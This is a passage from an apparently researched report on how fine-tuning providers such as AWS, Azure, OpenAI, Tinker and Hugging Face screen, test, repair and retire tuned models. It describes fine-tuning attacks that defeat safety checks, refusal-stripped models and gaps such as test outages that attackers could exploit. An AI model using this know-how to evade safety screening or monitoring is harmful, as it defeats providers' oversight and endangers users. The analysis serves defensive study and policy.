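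Anthropic set at least some of the screening rules. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that appears when automated tests find that a job may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. AWS tells customers to check their data against Anthropic's usage policies and to contact AWS support if the problem continues. AWS doesn't say which company runs the tests, but they probably run in the customer's AWS environment, because Anthropic says that training data stays there.

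Screening training data by content alone would have caused trouble for legitimate customers. In its own demonstration, Anthropic tuned a model to moderate forum comments, raising its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. The training data for such a model has to include insults, threats and explicit content, which a simple filter would reject.

Anthropic also claimed that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. The announcement doesn't describe the technique or give attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked or whether another host could copy it.

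AWS also monitors models in use, running classifiers on requests and answers to detect violations of its own policy or the developer's (*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). The process is fully automated, so nobody at AWS reads the text. This protects customers' privacy, but no reviewer can check whether an alarm was a mistake.

Anthropic decides when to retire Claude models on AWS, within limits that AWS sets. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, a developer moves an old model to "Legacy" status, normally at least six months before the model shuts down. During that period, customers can keep using models they have already tuned, but they can't start new tuning jobs. Claude 3 Haiku became Legacy on March 10, 2026 in Oregon, where Anthropic had first offered fine-tuning, and shut down there on September 10. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives November shutdown dates for the last six regions. All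 six were due to become Legacy by mid-October, so the service has closed to new tuning jobs.

A developer can negotiate more control over when a host retires its model. AWS's *Model lifecycle* makes an exception for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which has no separate minimum period on Bedrock. The model follows OpenAI's retirement terms, which include exceptions for safety or compliance. OpenAI can apparently withdraw a dangerous model from a competitor's cloud as quickly as from its own service.

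### OpenAI models on Azure

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft does the screening and testing. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the tuned model and scores the answers for the same four kinds of harm. A model that scores too high can't be deployed. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters.

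These checks would catch an openly violent dataset, but insecure code and bad financial advice fall outside all four categories. A simulated conversation might reveal the broader misalignment that such data can cause, but only if it covered subjects where the misalignment shows.

Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, and it tells the customer which categories caused the failure. Honest customers need this feedback to know what to fix, but attackers also get it for free. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict from the evaluation, so if researchers later discovered a new attack, Microsoft could not search old scores for suspicious models and would have to test the models again.

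Customers can also pause a job and use the model as it stands, but pausing does not avoid the safety evaluations. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says the company completes them before the paused model can be deployed.

The same guide tells customers to use the same system message in deployment as in training. PTST depends on a mismatch between the two, because it adds its safety prompt only after training. Microsoft could add such a prompt without telling customers, but its advice implies that the models might then perform worse.

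OpenAI trained these models, but Azure will keep offering fine-tuning for some of them after OpenAI stops. In February 2026, Microsoft announced that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Existing active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Under Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, existing Azure customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1 until at least April 14, 2027 and use the resulting models until October 14, 2027.

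Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models including GPT-4.1. Microsoft presumably has OpenAI's permission to keep tuning GPT-4.1, but once OpenAI's own fine-tuning service has closed, only Microsoft will be able to screen new jobs.

| | Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock | OpenAI models on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Who screens the data? | Automated tests based on Anthropic's terms | Microsoft |
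| Who tests the tuned model? | Not stated | Microsoft |
| Who can block a job? | The service, under Anthropic's terms | Microsoft, before training or before deployment |
| Who can supply a safer base model? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Can customers still start jobs? | No | Yes, but mostly existing customers |

Until recently, more platforms were offering fine-tuning. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026) reviewed 21 major AI platforms and found that the share offering both fine-tuning and learning from examples in the prompt rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 71.4% in 2025. The closures at Anthropic and OpenAI go against this trend. They also leave hosts with fewer competitors that sell closed models and have every kind of access, although Azure was offering fine-tuning of OpenAI's newer GPT-5 in a private preview in May 2026.

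### Tinker

Thinking Machines both trains models and tunes models that others have trained. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, launched with other companies' open-weight models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* reported that these included Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, and that jobs ran on Thinking Machines' own computing clusters. The company has since trained and published Inkling and Inkling-Small. The table compares what it could do for its own models with what it could do for the others, whether or not it has done so.

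| Power | Inkling | Llama or Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the pretraining text | Yes, before pretraining | No |
| Harden the model | Yes, before or after release | Yes, with an extra training run |
| Reuse the original alignment data | Yes | Only if the developer published it |
| Monitor and stop jobs on Tinker | Yes | Yes |
| Stop other hosts from offering the model | No | No |

Thinking Machines therefore has an advantage with Inkling, but only in what it can do before release and how well it can prepare the model. If a customer starts a harmful fine-tuning job, the company has the same means of detecting and stopping it whichever model the customer chose.

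Tinker opened as a private beta, and developers and research groups had to ask Thinking Machines for access, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*. Early users came from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A waiting list lets a company check who its customers are, but it is also a normal way to ration scarce GPUs. InfoQ did not report how Thinking Machines chose among applicants.

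### When customers write the training loop

An Azure customer chooses a training method and a few settings, such as the number of epochs, and Microsoft's software does the rest. A Tinker customer supplies the data and the loss function, and writes a program that controls each training step and calls Tinker for the heavy computation. InfoQ names two of these calls: forward_backward, which runs a batch through the model and calculates how changing the weights would change the loss, and sample, which generates text from the model.

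Letting customers write their own losses is useful for research but causes problems for defenses that rely on a fixed procedure. Surgery, for example, adds a penalty whose strength, λ, the provider sets. In ordinary fine-tuning, every customer uses the same loss, so the provider can choose λ once by experiment. Custom losses may have very different scales. If one customer averages the loss over 100 examples and another sums it, the second loss is 100 times as large. The same λ would then have a hundredth of the effect on the second customer's training, even though neither customer did anything wrong.

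Gradient surgery is less sensitive to this, because it removes the conflicting part of an update regardless of the update's size. In the earlier SafeGrad example, it turned (−3, 1) into (−2, 2). If the customer's loss were ten times as large, it would turn (−30, 10) into (−20, 20), which points in the same direction. But SafeGrad then adds a pull of (1, 1) toward the base model. The final updates are (−1, 3) and (−19, 21), so the pull matters much less in the second case. The provider could fix this by scaling the pull by the same factor.

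Some customers may object to the provider changing their updates at all. A company that wants a model to write claims letters probably won't mind a few hidden refusal examples in the training data, but a researcher comparing two training methods needs to know exactly what went into each. Safety data added in secret could ruin the experiment.

Screening is harder too, because there may be no finished dataset to scan. The customer's program can send examples one batch at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers and the customer's program scores them. Those scores shape what the model learns, but a moderation model can't identify what the customer is rewarding from a score alone. The provider would have to compare the scores with the answers and look for a pattern.

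It is also unclear when to test the model. On Azure, the obvious time is between training and deployment, but a Tinker customer can sample from the model between updates. The provider could instead test at regular intervals. A basic audit cost about $1 in the auditing study, so testing every 500 updates would add about $10 to a run of 5,000 updates. That is affordable for a large run, but the audits in that study relied heavily on reading the customer's dataset.

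A hardened base model doesn't depend on the customer's cooperation, but hardening tends to fail after many training steps or with large updates. Tinker would need to limit the number of steps and the size of updates, including across runs that continue from earlier ones. Filtering the pretraining data would be the most durable defense, because the customer would have to send the missing knowledge through the provider's servers, whatever loss function the customer's program used.

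### A stage before open release

Thinking Machines presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between selling a model's answers and publishing its weights. A developer could start by giving a small group access to a new model's answers, then open monitored access to the public, then offer fine-tuning, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. The company accepts that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than access to answers alone. It argues the risk is lower than with open weights, because the provider can monitor customers, keep safeguards in place and revoke access.

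The extra stage would also help people who defend computer systems. Thinking Machines points out that the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. With hosted fine-tuning, a developer could let vetted teams do this without giving everyone the weights.

This argument is sound for a model whose weights are still private, but much weaker for Llama, Qwen and Inkling, whose weights anyone can download. A customer banned from Tinker can tune the same model elsewhere, though a model's size can make this harder. The larger Inkling model takes up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so just loading it requires 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while a smaller model may need only one.

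Adapter downloads also pose less risk while the base model is private. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, which are useless without the weights they modify. A developer could therefore let customers download adapters for an unreleased model and still control where the model runs. Once the developer published the base weights, those adapters would work anywhere, including any harmful ones it had missed. Before release, it would need to check the downloaded adapters again, as well as the base model.

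A staged release may also fail to reveal the attackers who matter most. An attacker who expects the weights to become public in six months can wait until then, so seeing little misuse on a monitored service is weak evidence that release is safe. The company has not yet said what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, but it plans a more detailed framework that includes conditions for stopping.

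### When the developer publishes its weights

A developer of open weights can also fine-tune its models for customers. Mistral, a French company that has published many of its models, is one example. On its own servers, Mistral can harden a model, use its private alignment data, and replace an old version with a safer one, just as a closed-model vendor can.

Mistral doesn't have those powers on other companies' services. In May 2026, Azure's fine-tuning menu listed Ministral-3B, which Microsoft groups with its open-source models, and Bedrock is due to serve Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B until March 30, 2027. If Mistral found that fine-tuning removed Mistral 7B's refusals too easily and trained a hardened replacement, it could offer the new version to its own customers at once. Other hosts would have to decide whether to switch, and the original would still be available to download.

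Hosts can also drop an open model for their own reasons. Twenty-six models from nine developers, including Mistral, Meta and Google, became Legacy on Bedrock on September 30, 2026. AWS describes the move to Legacy as the developer's decision, but nine companies seem unlikely to have independently chosen the same day, so AWS was probably reducing the number of models it offers. Customers who want to keep one of these models can move to another host.

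### The power that matters most in each service

Anthropic's most important power over Claude on Bedrock was its ability to end fine-tuning. Its undisclosed technique may have protected refusals well, but anyone can verify the effect of the closure, since no customer can start a new fine-tuning job. On Azure, the most important power is Microsoft's ability to refuse to deploy a tuned model. OpenAI could train a safer successor to GPT-4.1, but that would not protect customers who keep tuning the old one.

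On Tinker, Thinking Machines' control of customer accounts matters most, because customers can change almost everything about the training itself. Thinking Machines also trained Inkling, which would help it more if it had filtered out particular dangerous knowledge, but Inkling's model card does not establish that it did.

An open-weight developer such as Mistral has the most control over safety when it decides which weights to publish, because a safer version released later protects only the customers who choose it.

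## Repairing a fine-tuning service after an attack is found

When someone finds a way past a fine-tuning service's defenses, the provider can change the filter that screens uploads, change the tests that a tuned model has to pass, add or retrain a classifier that screens the model's answers, or retrain the base model so that the attack does less damage. The table lists these repairs from fastest to slowest, with rough time estimates for a provider with a capable team.

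| Repair | Time needed | Main cost | Models it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the data filter | Hours to days | Honest uploads that the stricter filter rejects | New jobs only |
| Change the post-training tests | Days | Running the tests and investigating false alarms | New jobs, and old models if the provider tests them again |
| Add or retrain an output classifier | Days to weeks | Extra computation on every request | Every model the provider serves |
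| Retrain the base model | Weeks to months | Training, testing and moving customers | Only models tuned from the new version |

Retraining the base model is the slowest and most expensive repair, and it doesn't fix models that have already been tuned. An output classifier covers all of those models as soon as the provider turns it on. The provider can also cover them all by having an untouched, aligned model write the first few words of each answer. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that this defense blocked most of several known attacks, about as well as an output filter did. This makes sense if safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer. But the paper also describes a new attack that the defense did not reliably stop.

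A provider will usually need more than one repair. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that a defense designed for one stage of the lifecycle rarely stopped attacks from another.

### Tuned models keep the old weights

A customer's fine-tuned model has weights W + ΔW, where W is the base model's weights and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning. If the developer later repairs the base by adding a change R, new jobs start from W + R, but the customer's existing model remains W + ΔW, without the repair. Loading an old adapter onto the repaired base carries the same risks as loading it onto a base that a host has hardened.

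OpenAI offers fine-tuning on snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model's weights, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. A repaired GPT-4.1 would presumably be a new snapshot, and models tuned from the April version would not change.

The provider can therefore retune each existing model from the repaired base, test it and keep it if it passes, or block it. Retuning requires the original data, which the customer may have deleted, and could repeat the attack if that data was malicious. The insurer would also have to recheck its claims letters, which could cost far more than the training. Testing is cheaper, but it finds only the problems it was designed to detect. Blocking is certain to work, but it breaks whatever the customer built on the model.

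Two features of OpenAI's service add to the work of repair. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, customers can start a job from a model they have already tuned, so a provider repairing the base model would have to redo some customers' jobs in sequence. OpenAI also keeps usable checkpoints from the last three epochs of each job, and an earlier checkpoint may behave differently from the final one. A thousand jobs could therefore leave about 3,000 versions to test.

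### One base model with 1,000 tuned descendants

Suppose customers have tuned 1,000 models from a vendor's base model, and 20 of those customers used an attack that the vendor's checks missed. On day 0, a researcher reports the attack to the vendor.

By day 2, the vendor has changed its filter. This stops new uploads of the same kind, but all 1,000 models are still running. If the vendor kept the old uploads, it can scan them with the new filter too.

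By day 7, the vendor has a better test and runs it on every model. With the 56.2% detection and 1% false-alarm rates from the auditing study, it would find 11 of the 20 malicious models, miss nine, and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980. A test written for the reported attack should catch more. At about $1 per audit, this would cost $1,000, or $3,000 if the vendor tested three versions from each job.

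An output classifier, ready by day 14, covers those nine but also affects everyone else. If customers send a million harmless requests a day and the classifier blocks the answer to one in a thousand, it will wrongly block 1,000 answers a day. The vendor could reduce this number by using a strict threshold only for models with a high risk score.

On day 90, the vendor offers a repaired base. The vendor has blocked 11 models and cleared the false alarms, which leaves 989 models in use with the old weights. Tuning them all again would cost about $17,000 at the lowest price Fraser and colleagues paid for a job, or $119,000 at the auditing study's average of $120. If the stricter filter rejects 3% of the old uploads, about 30 customers will have to change their data before they can move to the repaired base. The vendor also has to keep running the classifier and testing for new attacks as long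 as any of the old models are in use.

Suppose a host tuned the same 1,000 models from open weights, and customers downloaded 400 of them. The researcher reports the attack to the developer but not to the host, and publishes it after 90 days.

| Day | Closed-model vendor | Host of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the report | Knows nothing |
| 2–14 | Changes the filter, retests all models, adds a classifier | Knows nothing |
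| 90 | Offers a repaired base | Reads about the attack |
| 92–104 | Helps customers move | Changes the filter, retests its models, adds a classifier for the 600 it still controls |
| Later | Supports old and new versions | Offers a repaired base if the developer publishes one or the host makes its own |

If malicious models were downloaded at the same rate as the others, the host could not repair eight of the 20. The true number would probably be higher, because attackers have more reason than most customers to download their models.

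Most of the host's delay in this example comes from learning about the attack late. If the researcher had told both companies on day 0, the host could have made the first three repairs as quickly as the vendor. Only repairing the base model would still depend on the developer, or on the host's willingness to pay for its own retraining.

### How OpenAI's checks have changed

OpenAI's fine-tuning service is a useful example of real repairs because the company has described its checks several times and customers have discussed them in public. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, OpenAI screened training data with its Moderation API (a public classifier of harmful text) and a second system based on GPT-4. The company said this screening was meant to preserve the default model's safety features.

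Qi and colleagues, whose attacks got past those checks, shared their results with OpenAI before publishing them in October 2023. They wrote that some mitigations "may be deployed" as a result.

Over the following year, providers announced tests of the tuned models as well as the fine-tuning data. In May 2024, Microsoft introduced automated tests for harmful outputs along with GPT-4 fine-tuning on Azure, in the blog post *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024). That August, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) described continuous automated safety tests of tuned models and monitoring of their use.

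OpenAI's current guide lists 13 test categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm, illicit advice and highly sensitive data. OpenAI blocks a model if too many of its evaluated examples fail in any one category, and tells customers which category caused the problem so they can add better training data. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes the same tests for models tuned on pairs of better and worse answers, so one change to the tests can cover both training methods.

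OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these changes to a particular attack. Their timing is consistent with a response to research, but OpenAI was also opening more capable models to fine-tuning, which would have given it a reason to add tests anyway.

#### What customers report

Some unverified posts on developer forums suggest that the checks change without notice, though customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer reported that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. This suggests that the filter is stricter for some base models, which would be reasonable if newer models could do more harm. Another customer complained that a previously accepted dataset was blocked a month later, which suggests that the filter itself changed.

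Azure customers may have seen a similar change. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, Lin (2025) reported that image files accepted for GPT-4o a month earlier now failed. The filter had begun to classify most of the images as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

A different customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that the same data, random seed and settings had once produced a model that passed OpenAI's tests and later produced one that failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. That sounds more like a fault in the tests than a deliberate tightening of them.

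Stricter filters can frustrate honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o mini to classify political speech, although the same task had run on GPT-3.5. Another customer checked 900 examples with the public Moderation API and removed the 17 it flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the file. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a case much like this. Several customers complained that OpenAI did not identify the offending lines, so they had to look for them by trial and error.

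A safety test can also stop working. In a 2026 post, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer published a job log in which training finished after about 45 minutes and the safety test then failed three times because of internal errors. The customer asked whether the tuned model was usable. If a provider releases models while its test is down, attackers can wait for an outage, but blocking the models stops every customer. According to the post, an earlier outage in February 2026 affected several customers with harmless data.

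OpenAI seems to reveal little about such changes. When a customer in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* asked for release notes about a fix to the same test, the person who had announced it had nothing further to share. A change log listing dates and affected models would help customers understand a sudden rejection without revealing how the filter works.

### Reporting an attack

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers defeated the safeguards of several vendors' fine-tuning services in 2024 and 2025, including those for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models.

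Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) worked on *Covert Malicious Finetuning* through OpenAI's external red-teaming program, which lets outsiders look for weaknesses, and gave the company more than 90 days' notice before publishing. At the time, only trusted commercial partners could fine-tune GPT-4, so the public could not carry out the attack. Limiting access in this way gives the vendor time to repair the model.

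*No, of Course I Can!* gives an unusually precise record of a vendor's response. The researchers first contacted OpenAI on January 17, 2025, and filed a formal security bug on January 23. OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and paid a bounty on February 21. Anthropic also confirmed that it understood the vulnerability, and both companies gave permission to publish. Neither company's published statement describes a fix, so the dates don't show whether there was a repair or how long it took.

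Other researchers have had more trouble getting an answer. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) concerns attacks through prompts. Its researchers wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and May 2026, received no meaningful feedback, and found no other way to report a jailbreak. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the findings to the responsible teams.

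It is unclear whether the public bounty that OpenAI introduced in March 2026 covers fine-tuning attacks. The bounty lists risks from AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and weaknesses in account controls (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks and doesn't mention fine-tuning, but it may still reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An attack that a better data filter could stop might qualify more easily than one that only a new base model could fix, even though the second would be more serious.

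Private programs pay for some jailbreaks. In 2026, OpenAI raised the reward for a universal jailbreak in its biology program from $25,000 to $50,000. Researchers in that program try to defeat a biosafety challenge, and a filter or classifier may be enough to block the jailbreaks they find.

The usual 90-day disclosure period is ample for adding a new filter, but it is also poorly suited to repairing weights. Microsoft took about three months to retrain DeepSeek-R1 for safety, and a similar repair would use up the whole period before any customer had tuned the new model. The vendor could ask researchers to wait longer before publishing, but customers would then be running vulnerable models without knowing it.

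### Has a vendor retrained a base model in response?

No vendor appears to have said publicly that it retrained a base model because of a fine-tuning attack. OpenAI's announcements and guides describe screening, testing and monitoring, but not a repaired base model. The only GPT-4.1 snapshots it offers for supervised fine-tuning are dated April 14, 2025, which is weak evidence that it never issued a repaired version for customers to tune. OpenAI may have used what it learned from attacks when training later models, but vendors rarely explain every reason for changing their training.

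No vendor appears to have described how it hardened a customer-tunable model at the alignment stage in enough detail to identify the method. The closest case is Anthropic's undisclosed technique for tuning Claude 3 Haiku, which could have been a hardened base model, a change to the tuning procedure, or something else.

Vendors may have good security reasons to keep their methods secret, but they could still publish the date of a repair, the affected model snapshots, and attack success rates after fine-tuning the old and new versions.

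### What a host has to wait for

A host has to wait for the developer only if it wants the developer's own repair to the base model, or if the developer is withholding details of the attack. But the host of a private model has no alternative to the developer's repair. Microsoft, for example, presumably cannot retrain OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without permission.

Customers may not get a clear explanation even from a provider's close commercial partner. When Lin asked about the rejected images, a Microsoft moderator replied that OpenAI had "likely" updated its validation and moderation policies. The moderator apparently didn't know exactly what had changed, though other teams at Microsoft may have.

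Companies can look up known flaws in ordinary software by CVE number, a public identifier that security researchers and vendors share. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* notes that jailbreaks don't receive these numbers and that AI developers often don't communicate about them. The same seems largely true of fine-tuning attacks. There appears to be no common channel for telling every host of an open model about such an attack or for sending them a repaired version. Developers may notify large hosts privately, but a small host would probably have to follow new research and check the developer's model page.

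Researchers can report a flaw directly to hosts, but not every host will fix it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a different kind of flaw, a side channel, which reveals information through by-products of a service's operation. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025, with help from Microsoft's security team. OpenAI and xAI had addressed the flaw by August, Mistral by September, and Microsoft across its Azure-hosted models by October. Some other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied.

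A researcher who finds a fine-tuning attack on a popular open model could tell the developer and the main hosts at the same time, so that the hosts can start on filters and tests immediately. But more people could then leak the attack before anyone had repaired the base model, so the researcher might send hosts only enough detail to recognize malicious uploads.

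## Retiring a model, and why released weights cannot be recalled

After a provider improves its filters and tests, it may still be serving harmful tuned models that it never identified. It can remove these by retiring the base model and every model tuned from it. OpenAI is due to shut down every model that its customers have tuned from GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

Withdrawing a model can mean four things. A provider can close it to new fine-tuning jobs, shut down the versions customers have already tuned, or remove it from a host's list of available models. The fourth meaning, recalling every copy so that nobody can run the model, goes much further.

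| Act | Who can do it for a closed model | Who can do it for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Close it to new tuning | The vendor, or a licensed host on its own service | Each host, on its own service |
| Shut down tuned versions | Whichever company serves them | The host, except for copies that customers downloaded |
| Remove it from a menu | The host or the developer, depending on their agreement | Each host or model-sharing site |
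| Recall every copy | The vendor, together with any host that holds the weights | Nobody |

The last row assumes that nobody has stolen the closed model's weights.

OpenAI has combined these acts in different ways. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped new tuning of davinci-002, an old text-completion model, in October 2024, but scheduled versions already tuned from it to shut down in October 2026. In September 2024 it shut down a 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo but kept customers' tuned versions running. But when it replaced its original fine-tuning interface, models tuned through the old one stopped working on January 4, 2024, and customers had to tune new ones.

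### How OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI is now closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages and retiring the models underneath it.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never run fine-tuning can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
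| January 6, 2027 | The remaining customers can't start new jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, with their tuned versions |

In May, OpenAI told customers that their tuned models would keep working until it deprecated the base models. OpenAI defines a deprecated model as one whose retirement it has announced, and customers can still use it until the shutdown date. Customers tuning GPT-4.1 did not learn that date until October 14.

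In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum thread from May, a customer reported that only the GPT-4.1 models were open to supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini to reinforcement learning. If so, the only models left to tune after October 23 were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The two January dates are so close that a customer who starts a job on January 5 will be able to use the result for only about nine days.

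OpenAI also gave less notice for GPT-4.1 than its policy requires. The policy sets a minimum of six months for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-5 got six months, from June 11 to December 11, 2026, but GPT-4.1 got three. The policy allows shorter notice when "safety or compliance concerns" require it, and an earlier version added that OpenAI would then give as much notice as reasonably possible. OpenAI has not said that it used this exception for GPT-4.1 or otherwise explained the shorter notice.

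OpenAI gave commercial and technical reasons for closing the service. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes its email to developers, which said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats. The company also said that prompting was now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." One customer on the forum suspected a shortage of computing power. OpenAI did not mention attacks on fine-tuning, and the closure is not evidence that it was worried about them, but it will end new attacks through the self-serve platform.

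### What customers lose

OpenAI holds the tuned weights, so its customers lose the model they paid to train. One customer in the forum thread asked whether the money spent tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

The insurer from earlier sections would still have its file of claims letters. It could put instructions and a few sample letters in the prompt of a newer model, which might work as well as tuning if OpenAI is right about its recent models. It could also tune an open model on the same file. Either way, it would have to check the new letters as carefully as it checked the old ones.

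A customer that needs more time can ask OpenAI's sales team about dedicated capacity, which may keep a model available after its shutdown date. Customers that already tune GPT-4.1 on Azure have nine more months because Microsoft sets its own schedule. OpenAI's January shutdown therefore will not remove a harmful GPT-4.1 that someone tuned on Azure. Microsoft would have to find and remove that model itself or wait for the retirement date it has set.

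### What Google and Anthropic still offer

Google still offers fine-tuning, but apparently only for older models. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gave instructions for starting a job, and the *Model Fine-Tuning Guide* for gemini-ex, a third-party software library, listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite as tunable. Customers can tune models only through Google's cloud platform. The simpler Gemini API has had no tunable model since May 2025, although Google planned to restore the feature, according to its *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*.

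When Google retires a base model, its customers face the same problem as OpenAI's. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer running a production service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in spring 2026 that Google planned to shut that model down on June 17 and offered no tuning for any Gemini 3 model. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, another customer found that Google's console gave a tuned model the same expiry date as its base. The reply on the forum was only that the tuned model was still supported "at this time".

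Anthropic appears to offer no fine-tuning to new customers. Sawers listed Claude on Amazon Bedrock as an alternative in May 2026, but by then Claude 3 Haiku had been closed to new fine-tuning jobs in Oregon for two months. AWS warned customers who had already tuned the model that they might lose access if they didn't use it for 15 days. It also told them to expect the developer to set higher prices in the final months, which encourages them to move before the deadline.

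### WizardLM-2

A developer that publishes its weights cannot retire a model in these ways. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of Mistral's open Mixtral-8x22B. Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* reports that Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, the researchers said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing.

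Several people had already downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to the same two sites. 404 Media concluded in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that nobody could now remove it from the internet.

Hosts did not have to follow Microsoft's decision either. OctoAI, a company that served open models, had put WizardLM-2 online just before the withdrawal. It kept the model available under another name and commissioned tests from Vijil, an evaluation company. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports an overall score of 98.33 for the model (higher is better), compared with 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was built on and 92.93 for the smaller Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

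The last of those figures looks like a mistake. The other two totals are simple averages of the nine test categories, but Mixtral 8x7B Instruct's nine scores average 98.49. WizardLM-2 therefore scored about as well as an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The tests covered insults, profanity, threats and similar text, so they did not measure dangerous knowledge.

A few hours online were enough to make the release of WizardLM-2 permanent, and a host could overrule the developer's judgment about safety with its own. WizardLM-2 was probably not very dangerous, but the same problem would be much more serious with a dangerous model.

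Advance notice can make a withdrawal even less effective. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, which users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organized to archive them and moved them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Notice protects a closed-model vendor's customers, but when models can be downloaded, people also learn from it what to copy before the deadline.

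### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face can stop distributing a model through its site. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The version's creator had advertised it for offensive cyber use with its refusals removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found on November 11 that the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 without refusals, along with an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. Other accounts were still advertising models for offensive security. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that version.

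Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model with its refusals removed may do these things on request, but its creator may not have designed it to. If Hugging Face judges purpose by the description on the model's page, a creator can keep the weights online by rewriting the description. If it judged by what the model can do, it would have to test thousands of models and would also remove some that security researchers use.

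Malware is easier to judge, since a file that attacks the user's computer has no legitimate use on the site, but removal can still come late. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI model that contained software for stealing passwords and other data. The fake recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours before Hugging Face disabled it, though the attackers probably inflated that number. In November, Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled five more malicious models after 2,428 downloads, but that a copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama.

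### How many models have had their refusals removed

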